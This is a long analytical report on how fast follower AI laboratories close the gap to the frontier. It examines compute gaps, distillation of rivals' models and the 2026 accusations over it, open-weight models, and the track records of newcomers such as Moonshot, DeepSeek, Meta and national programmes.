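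Several laboratories followed o1 within months. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview 11 weeks after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February. Replication can happen much earlier than release. Ho had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so neither the public delay nor the rumoured two weeks accurately measures how long replication took.

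Academics have come close to a leading result with little information about how it was achieved. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, knowing the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training methods. On the proteins from a 2020 prediction contest, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. By Ho's rough estimate, the academics used about half as much compute as DeepMind. They had a narrow, well-defined target, so their success is weaker evidence of how quickly a small team could copy a general-purpose model.

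A cheaper way to get a capability is to run a model that someone else has trained. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming chip, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July 2025, while o1, a model less than eight months older, scored 52. But Qwen scored lower than o1 on GPQA-Diamond (71% against 75%) and MMLU-Pro (81% against 84%). Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

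By November 2026 Epoch AI listed no newer estimate for consumer hardware, but in September 2026 it estimated that the overall price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had found that the price of a given benchmark performance was falling 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold of that. The strongest open-weight models have become too large for a home computer. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3.

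### Can savings make up for a tenfold compute gap?

In an April 2026 essay, Ho asks whether laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete at the frontier. Ho argues that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the compute-poor more than the compute-rich. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Ho considers three ways a compute-poor laboratory might gain more.

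Ho thinks that inventing better methods favours laboratories with more compute, if anyone. A shortage of compute may push a laboratory to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a leader may avoid risking an enormous training run on them. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. They can also pay more, with junior researchers earning roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

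**Copying the leaders' methods** can save research costs, but the follower still needs time to work out the method and then train a model. If training takes three months, the leader has another three months to advance. Leaders can also copy followers, since engineers move in both directions and leaders can study the follower's publications and open weights.

Distillation from the leaders' models is the only route that clearly helps followers more than leaders. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold disadvantage by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it.

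Ho concludes that compute-poor laboratories probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, but doesn't rule it out, especially after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. The argument about copying treats leaders and followers as somewhat too alike. A follower has more to learn from a leader than the reverse, as in Gan's model, where diffusion is proportional to the gap. On the other hand, Chinese laboratories publish much more than the American leaders do, which makes Chinese methods easier to copy. Ho's requirement also applies only to matching a moving frontier. To reach a fixed level, a follower can rely on savings that help everyone equally.

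### The verdict against later models

The models released since April are consistent with Ho's conclusion. Moonshot's best open-weight model was still about three months behind in December 2026, and no lab with little compute had taken the lead on the general indices. The leaders also kept increasing their spending on compute. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

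A three-month lag can fit Ho's argument even if the follower has only a tenth of the leaders' compute. Suppose the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and their efficiency tenfold, so their effective compute grows 50-fold. Three months of that growth is a factor of about 2.7, so the follower would have made up the remaining factor of nearly four through its own efficiency, copying and distillation. That agrees with Ho's guess that distillation can narrow the gap several times over. But if Moonshot trained with a third of the leaders' compute, the same lag would imply almost no special advantage.

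## How much do followers gain from rivals' outputs and from open weights?

A follower that stays only three months behind with a tenth of the leaders' compute must have some advantage that the leaders lack. It could be distilling their models or starting from weights that others have published. Forecasters need to know how much of its progress comes from these sources, because heavy reliance on copying can double the catch-up time in Gan's model.

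### How a model learns from a stronger one

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described for language-free tasks such as image recognition as well as for speech in 2015, the student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities. For a language model, training reduces the quantity

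L = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. L is zero only when the two agree on every token. Suppose the teacher has to name the capital of Australia and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a much more plausible mistake than Paris.

Outsiders can't do this with a closed model if its interface returns only text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert explains that what people now call distillation is mostly training on *synthetic data*. The developer collects the teacher's written answers and trains the student to predict them, reducing −ln(q) for each token, where q is the student's probability for the token the teacher wrote. The student sees only "Canberra", and would need many answers to the same question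 to learn anything about the teacher's probability for "Sydney". If the text includes the teacher's reasoning, the student can also learn the steps that led to the answer.

A follower can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) counts this as distillation too. It helps with tasks such as writing a report, where no program can check the answer. The follower needs more compute for this than for training on the stronger model's finished answers, because its own model has to produce all the attempts.

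Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many examples of these methods, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was paying for one expensive answer and reusing it many times.

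Lambert points out that a company that buys answers from a leader's model is using the leader's chips to produce its training data. For a laboratory that has money but is short of chips, this is one of the few ways to get more compute.

Leading AI developers now often hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled experiments that student models still gained some capability from the reasoning summaries of commercial frontier models.

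Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training but can't reproduce a whole model. The developer still needs a base model and the compute to train it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading American developers' industry body, adds that the result depends partly on how many of the teacher model's outputs the developer can get. But Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher model's answers make the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

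### How much compute distillation saves

The clearest public results come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 into four smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists their scores on two sets of math problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing scores 25%. The last column shows how much of R1's margin over guessing each smaller model kept.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Share of R1's GPQA margin |
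|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 52% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 19% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its size.

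The smallest student still solves 84% of the MATH problems but does little better than guessing on GPQA. MATH scores alone would therefore overstate how much distillation transfers to a tiny model. GPQA requires much more scientific knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

The table leaves out the students' scores before distillation, so it shows what they failed to learn but not how much they gained. To estimate the gain, Ho compared the distilled models with models that reached the same scores through ordinary pre-training. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH.

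Ho found two rough pieces of evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially tests of factual recall.

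Ho infers from this a several-fold saving in compute across a broad range of skills. The inference is cautious, but the evidence is thin because one example measures training data and the other measures model size, and neither converts neatly into compute. Both examples also describe developers who could use their own models or open ones as teachers. An outsider with only the text from a rival's model might save less.

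### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of using its models' hidden reasoning to train R1. Anthropic made much more detailed charges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together drawn over 16 million exchanges from Claude in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic said Moonshot and MiniMax mostly sought examples of programming and of agents using software tools, while DeepSeek was interested in reasoning and also used Claude as a grader. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own models.

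Anthropic published larger figures in September. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July. Alibaba's use peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and six days at that rate would exceed the February total for all three companies.

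Lambert guesses that an exchange of this kind contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Applied to all of Anthropic's counts, that gives the following amounts of text:

| Company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
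| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

The two Moonshot figures may overlap, because the September report covers activity from December 2025 onwards. For comparison, Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Lambert's team trained Olmo 3 on a 20-billion-token dataset that a developer could build in this way. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba therefore had enough text to improve their models' post-training, if they used most of it for that purpose. Anthropic can count the exchanges but can't see how the companies used them.

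In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for this and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Moonshot also announced Kimi K3 only about five weeks after Fable's general release, so Fable's outputs can hardly have influenced more than the last stage of training. Later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) confirmed that one distillation case had involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

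Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about its distillation in November, and neither did Z.ai. US Commerce Department officials had raised the subject with Chinese officials in July at a meeting in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

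Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) sets out the Chinese case at greater length and accuses the Americans of a double standard, because researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known early models on text from OpenAI's models. Elon Musk also acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said AI companies generally distill one another's models. But the double standard is irrelevant to how much a follower gains.

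### How Washington and the companies responded

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. In a memorandum the next day, the White House promised companies more help with detection and said the government would look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It also accepted ordinary distillation as an essential part of the AI industry.

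These measures were needed partly because existing law covers distillation poorly. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June, when Anthropic was asking the government for help against Alibaba, that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Sokhansanj argues that copyright, patents and trade secrets don't cover it well either, since the distiller sees only answers the company gives ordinary customers. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract. Unauthorised access may be a crime, but that offence doesn't cover training on the answers.

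Restricting models also has drawbacks for leaders. Toner warns that strict detection will block some legitimate customers, and that a narrow focus on distillation could take attention from other threats. A follower that loses access to a leader's outputs could still learn from it in other ways. An employee can take an important method to a new job, since it may fit into a single sentence. Hackers reached internal discussions at OpenAI in 2023, and in 2026 other hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories.

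### Is distillation the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The AI Futures Project also attributes much of China's progress to distillation, along with algorithms discovered in America. The best evidence for this view is how much effort Chinese companies put into distillation. Alibaba has strong researchers and its own models, so it is unlikely to have collected 151 million exchanges if they were of little use.

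Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation is only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert calls it useful but not crucial to these companies' post-training. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges will have had a negligible effect on its V4 model. The effect may have been larger than that, because by the table's estimate the exchanges might contain nearly as much text as it takes to distil R1. But DeepSeek used them for several purposes and could already produce its own reasoning.

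Lambert's main argument is that a rival's answers can help a student model get started but can't replace reinforcement learning, which now produces many of the largest gains. In reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. In early 2025, DeepSeek trained a version of R1 from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that a model can even start without a rival's answers. That version learned to reason, though it was less efficient to train and its writing was less tidy.

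A laboratory that lost access to the model whose answers it trains on could also find other sources of data. American laboratories pay large sums to companies that hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts, but hiring them would cost more and take longer than buying answers from a model.

Toner falls between the two camps. She told senators that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow American companies so closely. She also said no one can tell from public information how large the boost is.

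Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how much a company has gained from distillation with how much it would lose if its access ended. A company that gained a great deal may still lose little, because it can switch to another teacher model, hire experts or spend more on reinforcement learning. Washington's claim is about past gains, but a forecast of what happens after a halt or a cut-off depends on the loss, which is probably smaller.

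A student model may also overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to successful distillation from Opus. But Anthropic controlled both models, unlike a company distilling from a rival. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

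### What would give an estimate in months

Nobody has published a sound estimate of how many months distillation takes off the lag. A rough idea of the scale comes from converting Ho's several-fold saving into time. If the leaders' effective compute grows G-fold a year, a follower that needs s times less compute gains

months gained = 12 · ln(s) / ln(G)

With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, G is 50, so a threefold saving is worth 3.4 months and a fivefold saving 4.9 months. If efficiency grows only threefold, G is 15 and the same savings are worth 4.9 and 7.1 months. On these figures, a laboratory that is now three months behind would be six to ten months behind without distillation.

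That probably overestimates the effect of a cut-off, because the calculation assumes that the saving applies to all of training and to every skill, and that the follower finds no substitute. It does show that "several-fold" is not a small effect when the lag is only a few months.

Researchers could measure the effect more directly by training two copies of one base model with equal budgets, one on a frontier model's outputs and the other on the best alternative data. If the first copy scored three points higher on the ECI, distillation would be worth about two and a half months at the frontier's recent speed of 14 points a year. The experiment would be expensive, because results from small models may not hold for large ones. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI investigate whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, and whether existing open-weight models could provide the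 same help.

Comparing laboratories is easier but less reliable. Anthropic attributed over twenty times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek, and in April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by about a month and a half of progress on the ECI. But MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot and did not have the leading Chinese model. The companies also differ in budget and skill, and Anthropic's counts leave out exchanges it failed to detect and all use of other companies' models. A strong laboratory that had verifiably never distilled a rival's models would make a much better comparison.

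The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced hacking, so a set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. If distillation matters a great deal, followers should therefore lag further in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this prediction, with a lag of about two months on a general index and four to five months in hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 does not, because CAISI found it six months behind in general ability and only four in hacking. These differences may also reflect how much each company chose to train on security tasks.

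### What has happened since the leaders tightened access

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, which should eventually provide the missing evidence. The early signs come mostly from unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, describes delays to GLM-5.5, a Z.ai model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai had planned to release it in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One source said the safeguards were partly to blame for this delay of about a month.

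A US rule that took effect on 19 November may cause a longer delay. It restricts how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, and the source said it could push GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this restriction and the one on rivals' outputs as arriving together. If the Chinese lag grows this winter, analysts will therefore find it hard to tell how much of the growth came from losing access to outputs and how much from losing computing power.

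A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers have also switched to distilling Google's models. As long as one leading company's model remains available, the others can make distillation harder but can't end it. Followers would then trail the best model they can still distil, and how much the safeguards slow them depends on how far that model is behind the frontier.

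Moonshot's latest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows no slowdown so far. It had the shortest lag at launch of the four models that Raschka compared. But Moonshot could have collected much of the training data before access became harder, so the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test.

### Open weights as a starting point

Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and have a model that was about three months behind the frontier at the start of December. Open weights thus set a minimum capability for all these actors, including those that could never train such a model. That minimum can rise when someone publishes a better model, but it can't fall, because nobody can recall the copies. For this reason AISI describes the risk of people misusing open models for hacking as irreversible.

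Open-weight models are also better than closed models for distillation. A developer that runs the teacher model on its own chips can see all of the model's probabilities and its full reasoning, so it can use the original form of distillation. It can also collect as many answers as it has the computing power to generate. The licence often allows this, and DeepSeek's licence for R1, for instance, expressly permits using R1 to train other models.

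Developers can also continue training the downloaded model. In March 2026 Cursor, an American programming tool, launched Composer 2 and advertised it as "frontier-level at coding". Outside developers discovered that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and one of Cursor's founders confirmed this. According to Fudan University, a Cursor employee later said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Without Kimi, Cursor would therefore have needed about a third more compute than it used. It would also have needed the data, skills and time to build a base model. Cursor had never built one, so avoiding that work may have helped it more than reducing the compute it needed.

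How much a follower gains from open weights depends on how far behind it is. A new company or a middle power can use them to skip years of work. Moonshot gains much less because it already makes the best open-weight model. If American companies blocked all access to their models' outputs, weaker Chinese laboratories could still learn from Moonshot's models, but Moonshot would have no stronger open model to learn from.

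Open weights usually come without the training data, the code or the records of failed experiments. Chinese laboratories often publish papers that explain their designs, but reading about a method doesn't give followers the experience of running it on thousands of chips.

Running the model is expensive too. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 1.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving many users at once takes many times more chips, and further training needs additional memory for every parameter it changes. An actor without the chips can pay a hosting company, and DeepSeek charged only $3.48 per million output tokens in April 2026. But a host can refuse a customer, so this actor is almost as dependent on others as the user of a closed model.

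How capable a model followers can get from open weights depends on decisions by a few companies, and some of them have changed their minds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "the path forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Epoch AI also saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example.

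## How fast have newcomers actually closed the distance?

Four of today's best-known challengers started in 2023: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, and Mistral in France. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and each newcomer had to hire a team, find chips and train its own models while the leading models kept improving. Their histories provide evidence about catch-up time that doesn't depend on which equation a forecaster chooses.

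### Firms that could buy the chips they wanted

xAI, founded by Elon Musk, had the most computing power of the four. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, about two years after it started. Epoch AI scores Grok 4 at 147.4 on the ECI, level with OpenAI's o3, which was then twelve weeks old. xAI got there by spending compute freely, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch's speculative estimate.

xAI does not seem to have stayed that close. When Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed the new releases of July 2026, it picked out Grok 4.5 for its low cost of $0.31 per test task. The models it listed within three points of the leader came from OpenAI and Moonshot. Nathan Lambert put it more bluntly in Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, remarking that "xAI barely exists now". That is an exaggeration, since the company, now called SpaceXAI, still has its huge Colossus 2 cluster.

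Meta matched the best closed model in July 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B, then fell behind with Llama 4 in April 2025. It had plenty of money and chips throughout. Lambert told Shao that Llama 4 failed because of internal politics, with vice-presidents competing to show that their own contributions had raised the benchmark scores. This is hearsay, though he said many people would give the same account. Meta then recruited a new team, and allegedly offered leading OpenAI researchers packages worth $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026).

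Muse Spark, the rebuilt team's first model, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and scores 155.1 on the ECI. The first models to score higher were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February, so Meta was two months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 12 days after Muse Spark and scored 3.5 points lower, which is about three months of progress at the frontier. The intervals around the two scores overlap, so the true difference could be smaller.

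Meta's chips and expensive hires put it perhaps three months ahead of a much smaller Chinese company, but not in the lead. Some of this progress may have happened without the hiring. The methods behind reasoning models and agents spread through the whole field during the same year, and Meta's old team might have recovered some of the lost ground under better management.

Google's position also suggests that chips aren't enough to catch up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, yet judges that it can't keep pace with the front-runners. Its evidence includes an informal survey in which fewer than one per cent of respondents preferred Gemini for programming, though programming is a narrow test of a general-purpose laboratory.

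### DeepSeek fell back while Moonshot moved closer

DeepSeek, backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, came close to the frontier sooner than xAI and with far less compute. It released R1 in January 2025, about a year and a half after it started. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that technical commentators attributed R1's low cost to its architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning, and ingenuity under American export controls.

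Later releases from DeepSeek and Moonshot went in opposite directions:

| Model | Release | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8.5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.1 months |

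The figures for R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are Raschka's and are based on the Progress Index. The others are based on the ECI. Moonshot's models tend to lag further on the ECI, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag there may be closer to four months than two. Moonshot's improvement since July would then be modest, though its improvement since November 2025 is clearer.

Of these releases, R1 brought DeepSeek closest to the frontier. A forecast based on R1 alone would have predicted a much shorter lag in 2026 than DeepSeek actually had, so coming close once is weak evidence that a newcomer can stay close.

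### How Moonshot got to Kimi K3

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in early 2023 with three other alumni of Tsinghua University. He had finished his doctorate in four years and done research at Google and Meta. According to The Wire China (2025), Apple tried to recruit him, but he returned to China in 2019. Moonshot announced its first model in October 2023, within a year of its founding.

Moonshot had far less money than the American leaders. Sacra, a market-research firm, lists a $1 billion round led by Alibaba in February 2024 and another $300 million that summer. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* reported, based on an internal letter by Yang, that the company raised $500 million more at the end of 2025 and then had over $1.4 billion in cash. Yang planned to spend the money on computing capacity for K3, and TechNode (2025) reported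 that the aim was to match the global frontier by 2026. Another $2 billion followed in May.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1, and could handle a million tokens at once. Fortune (2026) wrote that analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went further, citing tests by the company Arena in which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

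Kimi K3 was less of a bargain than R1 had been. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the latter over four times DeepSeek's April price. But Artificial Analysis found that K3 still cost only about a third as much per task as the leader, Claude Fable 5, and scored three points lower.

People who used Kimi K3 placed it a few months behind the frontier, which matches the ECI estimate. In Lambert's *Open models recap*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect reported after his first days with the model that its code was simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's Codex, but that Codex caught unusual cases it missed. For coding, he put Kimi K3 at the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which were then about four and three months old. thezvi guessed that the overall gap was six months, and that Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training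 than in pre-training.

Moonshot then raised over $3.5 billion more by the end of July, at eight times its valuation seven months earlier, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*. The earlier rounds listed by Sacra total about $3.8 billion, some of which was still unspent. Including the new round in the cost of Kimi K3 would almost double the apparent cost of catching up, although Moonshot received the money only after it had built the model.

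It is less clear why Moonshot could do so much with this budget. Lambert increasingly thinks that Chinese laboratories get more from each dollar than American ones, perhaps because of lower pay or an education that suits the work. A Moonshot engineer told him it helps that the company is only trying to catch up. Brand says Chinese laboratories also have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. But Lambert and Brand both believe that these companies have gained access to many more chips through smuggling and data centres abroad, so outsiders may be undercounting their compute and overestimating their efficiency.

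### Western companies that release open weights

Mistral, which started in the same year as Moonshot, released Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in October 2026. At the start of December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was three months behind the frontier, so Mistral was more than three months behind.

Amazon released the weights of Ergo in December 2026. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Amazon had tried to buy expertise in 2024 through a deal with the startup Adept, similar to one in which Microsoft had hired most of the technical staff of another startup, Inflection (Open Signal, 2026). Two and a half years after Amazon's deal, Ergo was still almost six months behind the frontier. Ergo may not be the best model Amazon could build, since a company that earns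 its money from cloud computing has less need to lead than a laboratory that sells access to its models.

Thinking Machines, an American startup founded in 2025 by former OpenAI staff, released its first model, Inkling, in the summer of 2026. Lambert judged its scores decent but below the frontier. He also noted that the company wanted a model that customers could easily adapt to their own tasks, a different aim from having the best scores.

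### National programmes

South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*. As part of a government-funded project, the telecommunications company SK Telecom unveiled its A.X K1 model in December 2025 and released A.X K2 in August 2026. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The plan allowed for about 70 days of training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. The team had about 16 trillion tokens of possible training text but enough computing time for only half of it.

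In the United Arab Emirates, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of six models also trained from scratch. The largest has 375 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token of training text. A.X K2 has 33 billion active parameters and trained on 8.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 33 × 10⁹ × 8.5 × 10¹²). K2-Horizon took about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and, speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5.

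These numbers allow a rough estimate of the lag. A.X K2 used about 1/39 of GPT-5's compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10- to 20-fold a year, that amount would be enough to match GPT-5 only 15 to 19 months after GPT-5's release. A.X K2 came out 12 months after GPT-5, so it was probably more than a year behind. The same calculation gives 13 to 17 months for K2-Horizon, which came out 13 months after GPT-5. K2-Horizon therefore matched GPT-5 at best, which means it lagged by at least 13 months.

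K2-Horizon's estimated lag is shorter when based on test results instead of compute. Its developers compared it with GLM-5.2 and three other open-weight models, and it came first or second on most of the agent and coding benchmarks, though it was weaker at expert science. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If K2-Horizon is as good as GLM-5.2 overall, it was nearly nine months behind at release. Since the developers chose the tests, the true lag is probably between nine months and the 13 implied by its compute.

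Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2* lists A.X K2 at 9 points on the Intelligence Index, while its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists K2-Horizon at 31. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, so neither score should be compared with those it published in the spring. SK Telecom used about 70% as much compute for A.X K2 as the Emirati team used for K2-Horizon, too small a difference to explain the gap. Better data and post-training are more likely reasons. For example, the Emirati team used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of its model in five areas, such as search and tool use, and then merged them.

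Neither programme has clearly shortened its country's lag. SK Telecom's second model scored over 30 percentage points higher than its first on some benchmarks and was trained on less text. But the frontier gains about nine ECI points in eight months, the time between the two models, so the second model had to be much better just to keep the lag from growing.

These programmes also relied on others' work, even though they trained their models from scratch. SK Telecom adopted attention designs from DeepSeek, took much of its English text from a public Nvidia dataset and used stronger open models to generate training data. Without such sources, it would have started much further behind. The Emirati team has now published its training data, code and intermediate versions as well as its weights, which should save the next country a lot of work.

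### How many people know how to do this?

The teams building China's leading models are small. Shao puts most of the laboratories at 100 to 200 people, and Brand describes research teams of 200 or 300. Caixin Global (2026) gives staff totals of about 300 for Moonshot, over 400 for MiniMax and over 1,000 for Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. Lambert counts seven or eight notable Chinese laboratories. Multiplying the team sizes by the number of laboratories suggests that roughly one to two thousand people in China have recently worked on a strong general-purpose model. Far fewer will have led a large training run.

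Many researchers at Chinese AI laboratories are very young. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that Chinese laboratories asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, while American ones asked for 5.5. Part of the difference arises because the study counted campus recruitment as requiring no experience. Among Chinese postings that stated a figure, the average was 3.4 years. Interconnected (2026) reports that many of the core researchers are doctoral students on one- or two-year internships, with full access to data and computing power.

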